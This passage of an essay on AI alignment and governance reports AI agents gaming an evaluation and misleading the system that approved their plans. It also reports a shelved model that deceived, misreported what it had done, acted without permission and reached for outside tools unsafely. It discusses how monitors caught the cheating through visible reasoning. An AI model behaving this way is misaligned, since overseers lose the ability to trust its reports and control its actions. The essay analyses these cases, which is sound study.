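Dai also expected people to use AI to manipulate one another's values, and thought attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has changed his mind, so an AI can learn to manipulate through practice. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to define. The experiments with elite debaters support part of this, although the AI's effect mostly faded.

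One reader replied to Dai that reflection is dangerous and gut feeling is the safeguard. A grand theory may imply that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, but people would still feel that this is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings are also unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Few people have a reliable gut feeling about whether it is acceptable to save the game and switch it off with no intention of ever resuming it. Dai later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other, but he doubted that this would protect people against something far more persuasive than a human demagogue.

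His proposed solutions rely on machines. AI could help people reflect more carefully, or people could transfer some power to AIs designed from the start to be safer than people. He also suggested an AI whose ultimate goal is whatever idealised people would conclude after long reflection in a safe and familiar environment. It would learn from real people in the meantime, but could stop following them if they became corrupted. The weakness, as with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, is that people could not easily tell whether the AI was right about them or had gone wrong.

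Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether human preferences are a good target for alignment. They say humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with those preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Slavery, for example, had the support of most respectable people in many societies. Their estimate seems too pessimistic, since people also abolished slavery, but abolition took centuries and was possible only because nobody had been able to make support for slavery permanent.

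### Two results on machines from 2026

The evidence on machines is newer and changes faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could correct bad behavior in other AI models. They chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, trying to correct it in a small open-weights model. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, try it for about 30 minutes on one processor and send the result to a separate evaluator.

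The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

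The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and the agents' best methods did better on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The agents had an unfair advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers could not. Their result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

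Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, as measured by automated conversations that try to provoke bad behavior. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe.

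The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent had tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. The monitor could catch the cheating because the agents usually wrote down their intentions as they reasoned. Regulators lack such a record of their inspectors' thinking, though future models may not reveal their intentions as readily.

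The main limitation is that the paper covers only the "well-characterized" failures in its title, meaning those for which someone has already built a good test. The most dangerous failures may be rare, new or well hidden. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why this limitation could be serious even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Somebody eventually has to combine many experiments into one judgment about whether the next model is safe, and no benchmark can score that judgment. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice. Some of these may be very unlike human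 mistakes. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model work out that it is being tested for scheming.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous AI. Suppose each generation of AI helps to certify the next, and each certificate has a 95% chance (an invented figure) of being right if the earlier ones were. After five generations, the chance that all of them were right is only 77%, so each certificate needs to be very reliable.

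OpenAI's experience in September shows how quickly a measured improvement can disappear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the company's most aligned. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

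Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model was better at finishing tasks than earlier ones, which tended to stop short. That is a plausible cause of these problems, because a model that learns to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "for anything regarding safety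 and alignment, there's a trade-off".

The episode can support either answer. Good behavior in one version did not carry over to the next, although the same company trained both. But OpenAI found the problem before release and could withhold the model, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had another version, GPT-6.2, ready by mid-November. No country can test a future president in thousands of simulated crises, reject him and have a replacement ready seven weeks later. Still, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision despite strong commercial reasons to release the model, so keeping the flawed model out of public use depended on some people doing their jobs properly.

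Moral education and moral enhancement look very slow compared with these results. Machines are already easier than people to improve when the task is only to change known bad behavior. But institutions have used laws and audits to restrain dishonest people for centuries, and nobody has yet restrained an AGI. The hardest comparison is between a person and a machine that each have unprecedented power, because there is no direct evidence about either.

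### How the two problems combine

If an AI is designed to do whatever its controllers want, a good outcome requires both that the AI actually obeys them and that they use it well. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 0.8 chance of being obedient and that, if it is, its controllers have a 0.7 chance of using it well. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

| | AI is obedient | Controllers use it well | Good outcome |
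|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| More obedient AI | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| More trustworthy controllers | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| More obedient AI, but worse controllers | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| AI that refuses half of all abuses | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Improving the controllers helps more in this example, mostly because raising their figure to 0.95 means a gain of 25 percentage points, compared with 15 for the AI. Each point helps about as much in either case. A sensible funder would also ask what each point costs, and researchers have a much clearer idea of how to make AI more obedient than of how to make its owners more trustworthy. But however good the AI becomes, the total cannot exceed 0.7 unless the controllers improve too.

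Greater obedience could also lower the controllers' figure, since it makes an AI-enabled coup less risky for the plotters. In the example, making the AI more obedient does more harm than good if it lowers that figure from 0.7 to below about 0.59. Nobody knows whether the effect is that large. A small increase in obedience may well do little to change which few companies and governments control the first AGIs.

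*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal problem" and recommends that governments prevent malicious actors from developing very capable AI systems. Strong security around model weights would also stop these actors from stealing a model. Both measures are worthwhile against criminals and hostile states, but they offer no protection if the malicious actor runs the government or owns the company that trained the model.

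An AI with good values of its own would not need good controllers. If its designers had a 0.6 chance of getting the values right, the chance of a good outcome would also be 0.6, slightly better than 0.56. This is the original case for Friendly AI. But in the other 40% of cases, the AI would have bad values and obey nobody, so nobody could correct it. Decent controllers of an obedient AI can at least fix the mistakes they notice.

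A law-following AI would be a compromise. If it refused half of the abuses that bad controllers attempted, and refusal was enough to prevent them, the second figure would rise from 0.7 to 0.85 and the total to 0.68. That is about as good as raising obedience to 0.95, without making the AI any more useful to a tyrant. But training an AI to refuse might also make it less obedient in ordinary matters, and the figures hold only if nobody trains the refusals away.

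Even rule by a well-meaning AI might not be a good outcome. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people unless they could effectively contest its decisions. Rost argues that political institutions have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, so that citizens can follow a ruler's reasons and judge his record. Transparency, accountability and the power of dismissal all depend on this ability, so they would tend to fail together if the ruler were far more intelligent than everyone else.

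This may not trouble someone who cares mainly about health, safety and prosperity. But someone who agrees with Pettit will want people to keep the power to overrule the AI or switch it off, however good its values are. Particular people would have to hold that power, so the outcome would again depend on how trustworthy they are.
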